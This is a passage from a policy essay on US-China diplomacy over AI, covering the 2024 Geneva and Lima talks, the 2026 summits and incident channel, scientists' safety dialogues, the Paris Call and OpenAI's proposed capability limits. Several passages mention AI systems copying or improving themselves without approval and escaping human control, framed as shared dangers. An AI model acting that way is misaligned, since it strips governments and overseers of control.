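Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent offered a small example of the first remedy on 10 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he recalled the first American trading voyage to China, in 1784, which exchanged ginseng for tea, porcelain and silk. The story predates both the Opium Wars and Sputnik, and it has no enemy. But few Americans know it, and he told it to the National Committee on US-China Relations, whose members needed little persuading.

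Accurate warnings can still be alarming. An official could report how close China's models are to American ones and what its companies have copied, and admit that nobody knows whether a lead in AI would last. Such a report would support better security and perhaps export controls, but not Vance's warning that a pause might leave Americans enslaved.

Politicians who back an AI agreement with China need protection from attack even if few voters care about AI. Kaufman quotes an American campaign manager whose candidate attacked an opponent over placing US troops under United Nations command. The manager wanted an issue that would make voters suspect the opponent was "squishy" on other things too. Rivals could use support for an AI agreement the same way, but a politician who backs one alongside members of the other party is harder to attack.

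### Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first talks devoted to AI, which Biden and Xi had agreed to the previous November. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement, and no second round appears to have followed before Biden left office. The meeting seems to have drawn little criticism at home, probably because neither side had conceded anything.

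In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Eric Schmidt's commission had recommended seeking such a promise in 2021. The promise was easy to make because neither government had shown any wish to leave that decision to a machine. It included no inspections and did not cover the software that warns a president of an attack or recommends a response. Biden had two months left in office, so his opponents had little to gain by attacking him for it. Neither government appears to have renounced the promise since.

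### The summits of 2026

Before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the press reported that both governments were considering official talks on AI. The governments made slow progress over the summer. On the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two countries' trade negotiators also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

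The September summit produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. It brought no major breakthrough, but the two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reports. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, cites a Chinese account in which Xi told Trump their countries could work together to prevent the misuse of AI. China soon called the dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

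The two governments used different names for the dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence". But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese State Council text announcing a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". This trivial difference let each government announce the deal at home in its own words, which is how the last remedy in the table is supposed to work.

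Trump's welcome for Xi was unpopular in Congress. ABC News' *Trump is giving China's Xi a warm welcome* (2026) describes a much chillier reception there than at the White House. IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026) reports that senators clashed over trade, AI, religious freedom and Beijing's alleged repression of critics abroad. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) shows Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim at a news conference on the summit, as their party pressed Trump over his dealings with Xi.

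But Trump also faced pressure to cooperate more. Seventeen Democratic senators urged him to negotiate common rules with Xi for testing advanced AI, and to consider a mutual pause in developing it, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). One of them was Maria Cantwell, whose office announced the appeal in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Cantwell had herself described AI as a race, so politicians who use that language can still ask for an agreement.

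The senators called for cooperation with China six weeks before an election that their party won by wide margins. That is evidence against the idea that voters will punish anyone who proposes such cooperation, although most senators were not on the ballot. No Republican joined the appeal, so it lacked the bipartisan support that would best protect a president.

According to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), Trump and Xi both rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow development. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reports. The September agreement may make an accident less dangerous, but it does not limit what either country can build.

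Berkowitz noted in September that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the incident channel. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Journalists have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", but China has not always accepted US calls after an incident. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak with his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call.

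According to Bessent, quoted by AsiaOne, the Shenzhen promise on military AI rules out autonomous AI only for "major military actions". He did not define "major", and a swarm of small drones might not count. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for what China calls "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

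Nobody can yet say whether these agreements will last. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington to test the détente. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. By early December neither government appeared to have published rules for the incident channel.

### Meetings between scientists

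Scientists have agreed on much more than their governments have. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The group issued a statement proposing red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or substantially help anyone build weapons of mass destruction. At a later meeting in Venice, the group asked governments to set up incident reporting and fund research on verification.

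The Brookings Institution has also held talks on AI and security with Tsinghua University in Beijing since 2019. In October 2026, experts at a Brookings event discussed practical ways to run the new official dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

Such meetings resemble Kaufman's workshops and share a weakness he calls the reentry problem, in which participants who have come to trust the other side return to colleagues who have not. He cites a study of peace projects that kept a few Abkhazian and Georgian organizations busy every summer but never reached other elites or ordinary people. China's travel warnings to its researchers and the attacks on Bernie Sanders's panel show that AI scientists face suspicion on both sides.

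Incident reporting was on the scientists' list in 2024 and on the two presidents' list in 2026. The scientists may have influenced the officials, or the officials may have thought of it independently, since the idea is fairly obvious. Records of who advised the negotiators would help show which happened.

### Can a shared danger unite rivals?

Giving rivals a common enemy is an old proposal for making peace. In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif divided 22 boys at an Oklahoma summer camp into two groups and had them compete for prizes. The groups soon burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins. Eating and watching films together did not reduce the hostility, but having to repair the camp's water supply and pull a stalled truck together did. The experiment is famous but not very strong evidence, because the staff manipulated the boys and an earlier attempt failed when the boys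 refused to turn on each other.

Losing human control over AI could be a shared danger of this kind, since an AI system that escapes control threatens both countries. But neither group at the camp gained anything by leaving the water off, whereas a government can hope to gain by continuing to develop AI while the other stops, and it can blame the other for the danger. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), published a week before the September summit, describes this problem in its full headline, "They each see the other as the problem".

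Whether fear of AI eases fear of China therefore depends on what people fear about AI. Those who fear that nobody can control a superintelligence have a reason to want limits on everyone, as most of the worried conservatives in the Engagious focus groups did. But fear of Chinese AI in particular gives people another reason to race. AsiaOne reports that after Shenzhen, Bessent cited cyberattacks using Chinese models as a reason for America to keep its lead.

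Some governments and companies have tried to cooperate without waiting for the United States and China. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Neither the United States nor China signed. The Paris Call may give the two powers a text to join later, but it does not yet address their rivalry.

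OpenAI made a stricter proposal on 30 November. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Brockman is also a founder and major donor of Leading the Future, which opposes policies that would help China gain superiority in AI. The two positions are compatible only if Chinese companies accept the limits too.

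The proposal might suit Beijing in one respect. A ceiling that applies to everyone lets the countries behind catch up while the leader waits, so it would not fix China in second place, a position Salib expects China to refuse. Americans who want the largest possible lead would probably oppose the proposal for the same reason.

The proposed measure of capability is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that companies would turn to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. These objections would be more serious for an agreement with China, because a country that expects cheating will not slow down based on a measure its rival can manipulate.

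### The case against softening

Critics of de-escalation, who can point to Chinese distillation and cyber-espionage, worry that softer language will hide a real threat. They fear that a public that hears only about the ginseng and tea trade won't fund better security. The reply is that officials can use moderate language and still discuss these threats. Macedonia's leaders moderated their language while keeping a tough refugee policy, and American officials could publish evidence of theft without adding that the country's survival is at stake. This reply assumes that officials know how large the threat is. If they badly underestimate it, calm language will make the mistake worse.

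Another objection is that China may not keep its promises. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking. The security company FireEye found the next year that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in 2014, before the agreement. In 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed.

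Promises deserve more trust when outsiders can easily check them. Outsiders can check the trade truce because manufacturers know whether their rare-earth magnets have arrived. They can check a limit on computing power only roughly; Epoch AI's estimate for the Horinger data centre, for example, spans a wide range. A promise that a human will approve each military action is very hard to check, because a software update could remove that step without any visible sign.

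Verification is not enough either, and here American experience supports Kaufman. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits it had accepted in 2015, but Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018. He objected to its expiry dates and to what it left out, so better inspections would not have saved it. An AI agreement that only one American party supports could end the same way, and Chinese negotiators surely know this.

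The last objection is that one country will exploit the other's restraint. If the United States slowed down alone, China could catch up. Chinese officials worry that the United States, which has several times China's computing power, would exploit Chinese restraint. Kaufman does not recommend disarming first. He thought that in Yugoslavia in 1990, Western mediators would have had to threaten any leader who refused to compromise while reassuring the frightened groups on every side. He thought even this would probably have failed, because the leaders were too stubborn or too constrained by their followers.

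In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a cautious way to begin de-escalation. One government announces a small concession, invites the other to match it, and keeps enough strength to respond if the other takes advantage. President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he promised not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't either. In the same speech, he asked Americans to re-examine their attitude toward the Soviet Union and reminded them of its heavy losses in the Second World War.

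Two months later the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. Kennedy won over his generals by promising to continue testing underground, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. He had combined a new story about the enemy, protection against the charge of weakness, and a ban that other countries could check from a distance. The speech doesn't fully explain the treaty, because the Cuban missile crisis had also frightened everyone eight months earlier. The treaty left underground tests legal because the two sides could not agree on inspections, and both kept testing underground for decades. An AI agreement of this kind might limit the largest data centres, which satellites can see, while the race continued in software that satellites can't detect.
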